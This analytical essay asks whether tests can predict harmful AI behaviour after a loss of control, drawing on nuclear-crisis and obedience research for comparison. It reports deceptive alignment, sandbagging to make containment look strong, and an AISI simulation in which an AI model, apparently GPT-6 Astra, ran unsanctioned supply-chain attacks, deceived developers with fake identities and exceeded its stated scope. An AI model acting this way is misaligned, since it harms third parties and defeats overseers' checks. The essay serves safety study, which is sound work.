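Suppose that a system is either safe or harmful, in the sense that it would cause harm after a loss of control. A safe system passes every test. A harmful one gives itself away in any single test with probability *b*. By Bayes' rule, after *n* independent tests without a failure, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{clean})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{clean})}=\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{safe})}\,(1-b)^n.$$

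If *b* is zero, the last factor is 1 and testing changes nothing. Someone who was 10 per cent confident that the system was harmful would still be so after a million clean tests. But if a harmful system misbehaves in one test out of a hundred, 300 clean tests reduce that 10 per cent to about half of 1 per cent. The premise that test results cannot pick out the safe system therefore amounts to claiming that *b* is close to zero, and whether that is true depends on the system.

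One reason *b* could be near zero is deceptive alignment. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, use this term for a model that knows enough about its situation to deliberately show the desired behaviour during an evaluation. They list it among the limits of testing and advise developers not to rely on behaviour alone. The danger depends on models noticing that they are being tested, and a later section gives the evidence for this.

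A test can also be too narrow to reveal a harmful disposition, even if the model conceals nothing. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model may say it does not object to being shut down, but this is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to avoid shutdown. Tests can also become less reliable when developers use them to guide training. If developers train a model directly on an evaluation, a pass no longer indicates low risk. Even if they only discard the training methods whose models fail, the same problem arises in a weaker form, and over the years the field could select for methods that produce deceptively aligned models.

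Barnett and Thiergart argue that, despite these problems, tests can establish a lower bound on what a system can do. They cannot establish an upper bound, because a system that fails a test may still have the ability. For example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws in a benchmark of buffer overflows. With new software around it, it exploited 71 per cent with one attempt at each flaw, and all of them with repeated attempts.

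This matters more for a system acting by itself than for one that criminals misuse. To assess misuse, testers have to be better than the likely attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart consider that feasible in principle, though current tests fall short. An autonomous system may be better than the testers at using its own abilities. It could also underperform on purpose. Developers can sometimes train this out by showing the model examples of the skill, but they have no examples of attacks that humans have not yet discovered.

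They are equally pessimistic about "honeypots", tests that offer a model an apparent chance to do harm unobserved. They think a honeypot can expose a misaligned system but can never provide robust evidence that a system is aligned. The formula above suggests that this is too strong as a general rule. Clean results are evidence if harmful systems sometimes misbehave in honeypots, and become worthless only as systems learn to recognise the tests. Researchers can investigate this by building models with known bad dispositions and counting how many the honeypots catch, although such models may be easier to catch than ones that turned out badly by accident.

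Barnett and Thiergart limit their conclusions to what they call the current paradigm, in which testers judge a system by its observed behaviour. Shevlane and colleagues had already raised the objection that researchers can also study a model's parameters and its activations (the values it computes while working). They hoped that such work would one day show how a model represents its goals and detect when its answers misreport the information it holds. Researchers might then be able to distinguish between two systems with identical test results.

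Outside researchers have begun to try this at OpenAI. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Goodfire, is to analyse the internals of models, mainly in order to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, is to send a team of six for four months to assess four claims:

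- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Researchers would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Only the claim about demanding tests concerns test behaviour in the ordinary sense. Evidence for the other claims would come from training data, intervention records and logs of real use. That evidence could lower the probability that a model is harmful even if *b* were zero.

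These plans have not yet produced results. Internal evidence is also limited because researchers collect it before the loss of control. It could reveal a plan that already exists, but would be much less useful for predicting one that the system will form only when new options appear. For example, an accurate early reading of Bostrom's sponsor-pleasing AI would have shown the goal of making the sponsor happy, but no plan to use electrodes.

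### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that we must succeed at aligning AI on the "first critical try", meaning the first time a system operates at a level of intelligence where a misaligned system would kill everyone. Earlier attempts with weaker systems do not count, because a failure there is survivable. Engineers in other fields also build things they cannot fully predict, but they can watch them break and improve them. He thinks researchers could solve alignment if they had unlimited retries, but they must apply what they learned under safe conditions to dangerous ones without a trial run.

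In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to overpower its makers and they can test and correct it, and "after", when it is strong enough to overpower them and whatever keeps it safe must already be working. They compare the problem to building space probes. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but no ground test quite reproduces the flight, and they can't bring the probe back for repairs. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that the critical moment may come even before a finished model reaches its testers, since a powerful misaligned system could escape during training or internal use.

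None of the losses of control in 2026 was critical in Yudkowsky's sense. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI restructured its research systems and continued training models, so there was a second try. Some losses of control are therefore recoverable at present levels of capability. This does not show at what level they become irrecoverable, and the premise of irreversibility depends on that level.

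### Safety cases

People who doubt that anyone can predict a system's behaviour after an escape may still think that developers can keep it safe by using several independent layers of protection, so that no single prediction has to be exact. Developers usually present such reasoning in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Developers of aircraft and nuclear power plants already write them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also describes a safety case as concluding only that a system is "acceptably safe" in its context. Anthropic published outlines of possible safety cases in 2024. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and hoped instead for a checkable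 argument that would ideally establish an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones. Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent in training will not do serious damage to outsiders. The developer might argue that the agent will probably not try to leave its sandbox, that it will probably fail if it tries, and that if it gets out, a monitor will alert staff in time. With invented probabilities of 20 per cent for an attempt, 5 per cent for a successful escape after an attempt, and 10 per cent for a late alarm after an escape, the chance of damage is

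$$0.2\times0.05\times0.1=0.001,$$

or one in a thousand. The figure for an attempt is the one that tests of propensity are worst at supplying. But even if the agent is certain to try, the result is only 0.005, or one in 200. The developer can put a limit on the danger while assuming the worst about the agent's intentions, provided the other two figures are right.

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind the year's best-known breach, adopted this approach, at least as an aim. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard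 to match. The guidelines do not cover deploying models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

The safety case is meant to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the details. Developers repair faulty training tasks so that models do not earn rewards for cheating, and they track whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. If nobody acknowledges a priority alarm within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. A colleague of the people who wrote the safety case looks for holes in it and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. Several senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone later discovers a flaw that could invalidate the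 case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI starts a plan for pausing the affected runs.

Thezvi would welcome all this but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that answering a list of remaining risks one by one covers only the risks somebody thought to list, and so misses the unforeseen options on which the argument against testing is based.

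### Layers that fail together

The multiplication in the example assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose there is also a probability *c* that a single cause defeats the sandbox and the monitor at once. If the agent is certain to try, the chance of damage becomes

$$c+(1-c)\times0.05\times0.1.$$

With *c* at 2 per cent, the chance that every layer fails is about 2.5 per cent, five times the earlier 0.5 per cent. Adding another layer that fails independently one time in ten, but has the same weakness to the common cause, lowers this only to about 2.05 per cent. Testing each layer by itself would not reveal *c*. Testers would have to attack all the layers together, and they would need about 300 independent attacks without a complete failure to rule out a *c* above 1 per cent.

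Growing capability is a plausible common cause. A more capable agent is more likely to find a flaw in its sandbox, and it may also be harder to monitor. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that its models become harder to monitor as they improve. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, therefore want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitoring. They also argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand.

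A model with a harmful disposition could undermine both a safeguard and the evidence that the safeguard works. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring, and keeps the training systems off the live internet. It tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This test is sensible if the models do their best, but a model that held back would make the sandbox look stronger than it is, and would also be the most likely to try to escape later. Disconnecting the systems from the internet is less vulnerable to this problem because it works the same way whatever the model intends, though staff still have to find every route to the internet.

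The common cause may also be the company itself. Months before the July breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of the company, blamed the breach on both bad security and sloppy training. OpenAI says that it takes security reports seriously and recognises that it needs to move faster. These accounts show how one release schedule could weaken the training, the sandbox and the monitoring together, but they do not prove that it did. A dissenting reviewer might notice such a weakness if the schedule allows enough time.

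## How predictable people are under extreme stress

Nuclear strategists argued over a similar problem during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union each tried to deter the other from attacking by threatening devastating retaliation. Strategists could study how leaders behaved while deterrence held, but several thought nobody could know what leaders would do once it had failed and nuclear weapons had begun to explode on both sides.

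No leader of a nuclear-armed country has ever had to respond to a nuclear attack. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945, but Japan had no nuclear weapons. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, a chapter in an Institute of Medicine volume on nuclear war, noted that every American-Soviet confrontation over Berlin, Korea, the Middle East, Cuba and the Indian Ocean had ended without fighting between the two countries' forces. More cases like these would not show how leaders behave after deterrence fails, because in each of them it was still working.

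### After deterrence fails

Whether leaders would retaliate is hard to predict for reasons beyond the lack of precedent. Extreme stress may impair their judgement, and the war may cut them off from information and from their own forces. Their earlier promises don't establish what they would do either. A government threatens retaliation to prevent an attack, but once the attack has come, retaliating can no longer prevent it and may bring more destruction on the government's own people. A president who had sincerely promised to retaliate might therefore hold back. Rage might also lead a president to retaliate after privately resolving never to do so.

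The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on this uncertainty in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). No sane leader can credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy both sides, but leaders can take steps that make an unintended war more likely. Schelling compared two nuclear powers to mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, but either can dance about on the loose gravel until the other gives in. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" and compared a long crisis to repeated Russian roulette. If each day of a stand-off carried a hypothetical 2 per cent risk of war, the risk over thirty days would be about 45 per cent.

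Schelling attributed the element of chance in a nuclear threat to something outside the threatener's control. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, object that somebody still has to decide to start a nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a confused American pilot strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another American plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and warning systems reported missiles that did not exist. Any of these events could have been the pretext for a war, but the leaders chose not to treat them that way, so much of the chance lies in the people who decide.

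Pauly and McDermott describe three ways in which chance can affect a crisis. An accident can force an unplanned choice on a leader. A leader may also lose self-control and decide in panic or anger, or may act calmly on a false alarm. And a leader may lose control of others, since officers do not always follow orders. In September 1944, for example, the head of the Royal Air Force, Charles Portal, told Arthur Harris to concentrate his bombers on German oil and transport. Harris continued to bomb cities, and in the following month only 6 per cent of his bomb tonnage went to oil targets.

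Pauly and McDermott's examples range from Alexander the Great's siege of Tyre to the storming of the US Capitol in 2021. They chose them to illustrate a theory, so the examples are good evidence that such things happen but don't show how often. But the paper also cites research finding that anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more pessimistic and cautious. An observer who knew which emotion would prevail could at least predict whether a leader would become more or less cautious.

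An adversary can sometimes forecast a leader's behaviour well from the leader's situation, without knowing his state of mind. Richard Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he was angry enough to do anything, including using nuclear weapons. He had eighteen bombers with thermonuclear weapons fly towards Soviet airspace. Nguyen Co Thach, a North Vietnamese diplomat, later explained that the threat had not worked because Nixon was withdrawing American troops step by step, so his "stick" was getting smaller whatever mood he was in.

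Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, doubted that a nuclear war could be kept limited, and his argument relied very little on psychology. When his paper *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* appeared in 1981, American planners hoped to limit a nuclear war by firing a few warning shots, waiting for the reply and answering in proportion. Ball thought the equipment this required would not survive the start of the war, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Strategist calls limited nuclear war 'nonsense'*. Radars and communication stations were large, fixed and easy to destroy. Airborne command posts could operate for about three days before exhausted crews, a shortage of engine oil and ruined landing fields stopped them. A leader who expected to lose all this would be under great pressure to launch everything while it was still possible.

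Ball's argument would apply even to a perfectly calm leader, who would have to decide without knowing what had happened and might be unable to tell anyone to stop. *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (LIN, 1983), a condensation of Ball's paper for an arms control mailing list, gives the hot line between Washington and Moscow as an example. The American terminals were inside the ground command centres, so an attack on Washington would have cut the line when the two sides most needed it. By the same account, 2 per cent of Soviet warheads could have left the American system unable to coordinate a measured response.

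Strategists roughly estimated how many nuclear detonations it would take for leaders to lose control. Ball doubted that leaders could stay in cool control "beyond the detonation of several tens of nuclear weapons", as quoted by Eureka Street. The International Institute for Strategic Studies had already suggested a limit of 50 to 100 detonations, according to a 1980 newspaper report, *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*. The two estimates support each other less than they seem to, because the same institute published Ball's paper and neither figure could come from observation.

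Ball expected an exchange between the superpowers' strategic forces to become an all-out war. It is consistent to believe that the war as a whole would take a fairly predictable course even though no one could foresee a particular leader's next order.

"People are unpredictable under extreme stress" can mean that nobody can predict what one person will do on one occasion, that nobody can predict what people will do on average, or that forecasters may be far too confident. Psychologists have found good evidence that single acts are hard to predict and that forecasters can be badly overconfident. The evidence that average behaviour is unpredictable is much weaker.

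### What forecasters expected of Milgram's participants

The best-known case of failed forecasts comes from the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers, for what he called a study of memory. Each man drew lots with another apparent volunteer, who was secretly working for Milgram, to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the participant always got that role.

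The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The participant sat at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts and from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", with the last two labelled only "XXX". The participant read out word pairs, and for each wrong answer he had to give a shock one step stronger than the last. The machine was fake, but it gave the participant a real 45-volt sample shock beforehand. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four fixed replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

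Milgram gave fourteen final-year psychology students a detailed account of the procedure and asked them to predict how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. On average they predicted that 1.2 per cent would go to 450 volts, and the highest prediction was 3 per cent. Milgram's colleagues mostly thought that few people, if any, would go beyond the "Very Strong Shock" range, which ended at 240 volts.

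All 40 participants went beyond that point, and 26 (65 per cent) continued to 450 volts. Of the 14 who refused, nine stopped right after the learner pounded on the wall, five at 300 volts and four at 315. With only 40 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 78 per cent, but the students' predictions were off by far more than sampling error could explain. The most pessimistic student's prediction implied that about one of the 40 men would continue to 450 volts.

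Psychiatrists did no better. Milgram writes in *The Perils of Obedience* that they expected most participants to stop at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out, and only 4 per cent to reach 300 volts. They were predicting the outcome of another version of the experiment, in which the learner protests in words, so their forecast is not directly comparable with the 26 out of 40 who went to the end. A majority also went to the end in the version with verbal protests.

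A simple scoring rule helps to separate the forecasters' mistake from the difficulty of the task. Take the probability a forecaster gave to an event, subtract 1 if it happened or 0 if it did not, and square the difference. Lower scores are better. For the question of whether each participant would go to 450 volts, the average scores would have been:

| Forecast for every participant | Average score |
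|---|---|
| 1.2%, the students' average | 0.63 |
| 50%, a confession of ignorance | 0.25 |
| 65%, the share who actually did | 0.23 |

The students would have done much better by admitting that they had no idea. Someone who knew the exact average in advance would have done only slightly better than that, because they still would not have known which 26 men would obey.

Whether Milgram's participants were under extreme stress is debatable. They were in no danger themselves, but many sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen had fits of nervous laughter, and Milgram had to stop one session when a participant's laughter turned into violent convulsions. Critics have questioned whether all the participants believed the shocks were real. When Milgram asked them afterwards how painful the last few shocks had been, their average answer was 13.4 on a 14-point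 scale. This is some evidence that they believed in the shocks, but participants who had just obeyed such orders may have been reluctant to admit either that they saw through the trick or that they fell for it.

A more important criticism for prediction is that obedience varied enormously across the 23 versions of the experiment Milgram ran. The share who obey depends on how the rooms, authorities and victims are arranged, although textbooks often treat 65 per cent as a fact about human nature. The students may have predicted badly because they thought about what sort of person would electrocute a stranger rather than how hard it is to walk out halfway through.

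Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated one of Milgram's arrangements with 70 adults in 2006 and found that the average rate of obedience was only slightly lower than 45 years earlier. To protect the participants, he ended each session at 150 volts, after the learner's first spoken protest. He relied on Milgram's finding that 79 per cent of participants who went past this point continued to the end. At that rate, if 70 people in 100 go past 150 volts, about 55 would go all the way. The extrapolation is reasonable, but it assumes that people in 2006 would have continued at the old rate, which Burger could not check because he stopped early.

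Burger also let some participants first watch another person refuse to go on. He expected this to reduce obedience, but it made no significant difference. An expert with four decades of results to draw on could therefore predict average obedience in a familiar setup, but he misjudged the effect of changing one part of it.

### One person on one occasion

After Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment* (1968), psychologists argued for years about whether someone who knows a person well can predict their individual acts, and not just their average behaviour. Mischel reviewed research on traits such as honesty, dependence and aggression, and found that behaviour in one situation was only weakly related to behaviour in another. The correlations seldom went much above 0.3, where 1 means that people keep exactly the same rank order in both situations and 0 means no relation.

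A correlation of 0.3 between people's honesty in one situation and in another is only a weak guide to how an individual will behave. If a person is more honest than most people in the first situation, the chance that he is also more honest than most in the second is about 60 per cent, assuming the usual bell-shaped distributions, compared with 50 per cent for a guess.

Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that psychologists had been looking at too few occasions. A single act, like a single exam question, reflects many passing influences. When Epstein averaged people's behaviour over a growing number of days, the averages became highly stable, for outwardly observable behaviour as well as for people's reports of their feelings. The effect follows from elementary statistics. If *r* is the correlation between any two occasions, the correlation between an average over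 *k* occasions and another average of the same length is

$$R_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

When *r* is 0.3, averaging over ten occasions raises the correlation to 0.81. Epstein's answer therefore does not contradict Mischel's finding, because Mischel was predicting behaviour on single occasions and Epstein was predicting averages over many.

For a crisis, the relevant quantity is a third one, the correlation between a long record and one further act:

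$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}.$$

| Occasions observed | Correlation with another average of the same length | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The right-hand column soon stops rising because more observation cannot remove the passing influences on any single act. Even if an observer had watched a person forever, their predictions would have a correlation of only 0.55 with the person's next act. They would be right about 68 per cent of the time on whether that act would be above or below the average person's.

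These figures also overstate how well behaviour can be predicted, because the formulas are valid only if the new occasion is as closely related to the old ones as the old ones are to one another. A biographer can average over hundreds of a politician's ordinary decisions, and a psychologist can average over students' ordinary days, but neither has any reason to think that a decision about nuclear retaliation is that closely related to them. A nuclear crisis may also depend on one decision, so the prediction errors cannot average out.

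### Regular effects of stress

Experiments suggest that stress shifts people's behaviour in a consistent direction rather than making it more erratic, and that the average shift is small. In *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2016), Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined experiments with more than 1,800 participants, comparing people who made decisions after a stressful task with people who had not done one. Stressed participants took more risks, pursued rewards more eagerly and made worse decisions, with an overall effect of 0.17 standard deviations. At that effect size, a randomly chosen stressed person would be more reckless than a randomly chosen unstressed person about 55 per cent of the time.

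The effect was 0.26 standard deviations on tasks where taking risks was a bad strategy, and practically zero on others. Laboratory stress usually means something like giving a speech to an unfriendly panel or holding a hand in ice water, so these results are a poor guide to how large the effects would be in a war. George had made the same complaint in 1986, because most experimenters tested students, usually alone and on simple tasks, whereas political leaders are older, have more experience and work with advisers.

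George relied instead on psychology and history. According to his summary, people under acute stress attend to fewer aspects of a situation, consider fewer options and think less about long-term consequences and side effects. They become less inventive and less open to information that contradicts their beliefs. They fall back on whatever has worked before, whether or not it fits the problem. They also tend to believe that they have run out of options while their opponent can still prevent disaster.

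The political scientist Ole Holsti found much of this in the documents of July and August 1914. As the crisis grew, European statesmen exchanged far more messages, yet they often disregarded information that did not match their expectations and thought increasingly about immediate consequences. Each side believed that its own choices and its allies' were narrowing, while its adversaries were relatively free. If every government thinks another can still stop the war, none feels obliged to, and Holsti concluded that the statesmen felt less and less responsible for the results of their actions.

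Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed a general version of this pattern in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They argued that when individuals, groups or organisations feel threatened, they take in less information, concentrate control in fewer hands and rely on well-practised responses. This can work well if the threat is familiar, but the old response may be the wrong one if circumstances have changed radically.

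The threat-rigidity thesis suggests that forecasters can look at what people have practised. George describes how organisations in a crisis may apply existing contingency plans without adapting them, especially when crises are frequent and time is short. An army's plans might therefore be a better guide to its conduct than its generals' stated values. None of this human evidence can show whether AI models fall back on trained habits in a similar way, which would have to be tested in experiments on models.

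But George also notes that stress can make an organisation less rigid, so that it departs from its routines, searches more widely for information and lets fewer bureaucratic quarrels get in the way. Whether this happens seems to depend a good deal on how much time the organisation has.

Moderate stress can also improve an individual's performance. Psychologists often draw the relation as an inverted U, in which performance rises with stress up to some point and then falls. The curve is a weak predictor. George points out that its peak differs between people, between tasks and even between attempts by the same person, and that working in a group also changes it. Unless someone has located the peak beforehand, the curve fits any result, because better performance can be attributed to moderate stress and worse performance to too much stress.

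### Leaders in real crises

George doubted the saying that every man has his breaking point, because few political leaders have broken down under the strain of hard decisions. Most had spent a career learning to cope with such strain. In detailed case studies of international crises, the quality of decisions often remained high and in important respects improved. But the historians could not measure how much stress each person was under, so some may have been under only moderate stress.

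There were exceptions. Stalin seems to have sunk into a temporary depression after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, came close to physical and emotional collapse after the failure of the Suez invasion in 1956. In the crisis before the war of June 1967, Israel's chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, briefly gave up his duties because of either stress or nicotine poisoning. A senior official in the Kennedy administration told George that two important members of the president's advisory group, whom he did not name, had been unable to cope during the Cuban missile crisis and had become passive.

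This list would be hard to turn into a rate, because nobody has counted the leaders who faced comparable pressure and because a collapse is easier to notice than a slight loss of judgement. George thought the less visible effects could be just as harmful. A mentally healthy leader may still make a bad decision if he stays calm by deciding too early, or by persuading himself that his chosen option has no serious drawbacks.

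A leader's first reaction may also be a poor guide to what he does next. When China entered the Korean War in 1950, Harry Truman impulsively blamed his Republican opponents, then settled down to deal with the crisis. George treats such defensive reactions as potentially useful because they give a person time to recover, if the situation allows it. Anyone forecasting Truman's policy from his outburst would have got it wrong, and the outburst would have mattered much more if he had needed to act within minutes.

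Training can make behaviour under stress better and more predictable. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (1996), by Teri Saunders, James Driskell and colleagues, combined 37 studies of programmes that teach people to handle stress and let them practise under gradually increasing pressure. On average the training reduced anxiety and improved performance. George also recommended sophisticated rehearsals for political leaders, so that they would do well in their first crisis. He offered no trial of such rehearsals, and they are limited because the participants know that no one will die. The threat-rigidity thesis suggests a further danger, that people who have thoroughly rehearsed one kind of crisis may apply the same solution to another kind.

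In most of the breakdowns George describes, other people noticed and could step in. Colleagues took over from the two passive advisers in 1962, and historians generally think Kennedy's group performed very well. Stepping in requires colleagues who are alive, reachable and not under the same strain, and who have some hours to act. If Ball was right about command and communications, a nuclear exchange would remove these conditions while putting leaders under more stress than any of their predecessors had known. Leaders' good record in past crises partly reflects the help they had, so it may overstate how well they would do without it.

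## Models tested with their safeguards removed

AI developers can switch off a safeguard on purpose and watch what the system does. Nuclear war can't be studied this way, because nobody could start a small one to see how leaders would behave.

What evaluators learn from these tests depends on where the safeguard is. A classifier that blocks dangerous output is a separate program, so switching it off leaves the model unchanged and the test records the output the model was already producing. A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, is part of the model's input, so removing it can change the output. Safety training is stored in the model's parameters, and removing it takes further training, which produces a somewhat different model.

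### Results with and without mitigations

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should test every model both before and after adding safeguards, and publish both results. The test without safeguards shows what an attacker could obtain by bypassing them or stealing the model. The test with safeguards shows whether the model refuses dangerous requests, including from people who try hard to trick it. If a company runs only the second test, a model may pass because its safeguards are strong or because it knows too little to be dangerous. If the model knows too little, the same safeguards could be too weak for its successor.

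Developers' practice was inconsistent in early 2025. OpenAI had published results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude, but did not define the term or give results with safeguards in place. Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1, whose parameters anyone could download.

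FAR.AI illustrated its proposal with four models. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated each model's dangerous knowledge by asking it chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. It then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
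|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

In the middle column o1 resembles GPT-4o, and in the last it resembles Gemini, so both columns are needed to show that o1 depends heavily on its safeguards. Theft of o1's parameters would therefore matter more than theft of Gemini's. FAR.AI presents this as a demonstration and admits that its cut-offs for "capable" and "compliant" were arbitrary. The chemistry score is also a rough stand-in for a real test without safeguards, since answering questions is much easier than making a weapon.

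OpenAI has published results on both the cyberattack capabilities and the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. It concluded that Astra met its "critical" capability threshold after the model built working attacks on a browser and a hardened operating system. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time in tests with cyber jailbreaks (inputs written to get past a model's refusals), compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker with five tries would still get through at least once about 36 per cent of the time, so the capability result remains relevant even with the better safeguard. These publications cover one company's model and don't show that other developers now report both kinds of result.

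This kind of reporting mainly addresses misuse and gives little information about what a model would do unasked.

### Attacks nobody asked for

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a pre-release version of Astra a cybersecurity exercise and counted how often the model attacked targets outside the exercise. In an earlier AISI test, agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs on the live internet. This time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole scenario, including every result of the agent's actions. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without intervention.

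Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that other programs depend on, and the damage can spread to everyone who installs it. Astra created fake identities to deceive simulated open-source developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews.

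Percentages alone don't show how much of the difference could be luck. In a hypothetical test with 48 runs per model, these rates would correspond to 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol, with 95% confidence intervals of about 18 to 43 per cent for Astra and about 2 to 17 per cent for Sol. That would be fairly strong evidence that Astra attacks more often than Sol, but not that it is four or five times as likely to attack. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5, which makes the comparison with that model weaker still. For instance, zero attacks in 24 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 per cent by the rule of three, which is higher than the rate for Sol above.

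The number of completed attacks also depends on both propensity and capability. Suppose two models each try a supply-chain attack in 30 per cent of runs, but one succeeds in a fifth of its attempts and the other nearly always succeeds. Their completion rates would be about 6 and 30 per cent, although they are equally inclined to attack. Some of the rise from Sol to Astra could therefore reflect greater skill. The completion rate may be the more useful measure for someone defending a real network, but a developer trying to correct the model's behaviour needs to separate propensity from capability.

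The wording of the instructions also affected the results. In another version of the test, AISI explicitly told Astra that it could attack only a listed set of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

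Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither earlier model did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks, so the 29.2 per cent partly reflects AISI's choice of reply. The choice is reasonable for a test of unsupervised behaviour, because an agent whose monitoring has failed may also get no useful answer.

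Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents with real targets, AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

### Two tests that rank the models differently

In OpenAI's own tests, the same two models ranked in the opposite order. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI said at Astra's launch that Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. OpenAI's system card for Astra also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Socket, which sells software security products, complains that the launch announcement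 left out the independent findings, though the system card describes them.

Both results could be correct. The tests used different tasks and counted different things, and AISI studied a pre-release version with the classifiers off. Since the July breach, OpenAI had also been training its models to stay within their original task and permissions. That training may keep Astra within those limits in situations like the ones in OpenAI's tests, but not in every situation.

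In AISI's simulation, Astra exceeded its authority more often than Sol, the opposite of what OpenAI's result alone would have suggested. Astra's rate was 29.2 per cent in the simulation, compared with 0 per cent in OpenAI's test. OpenAI's system card cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### The same model in its production setup

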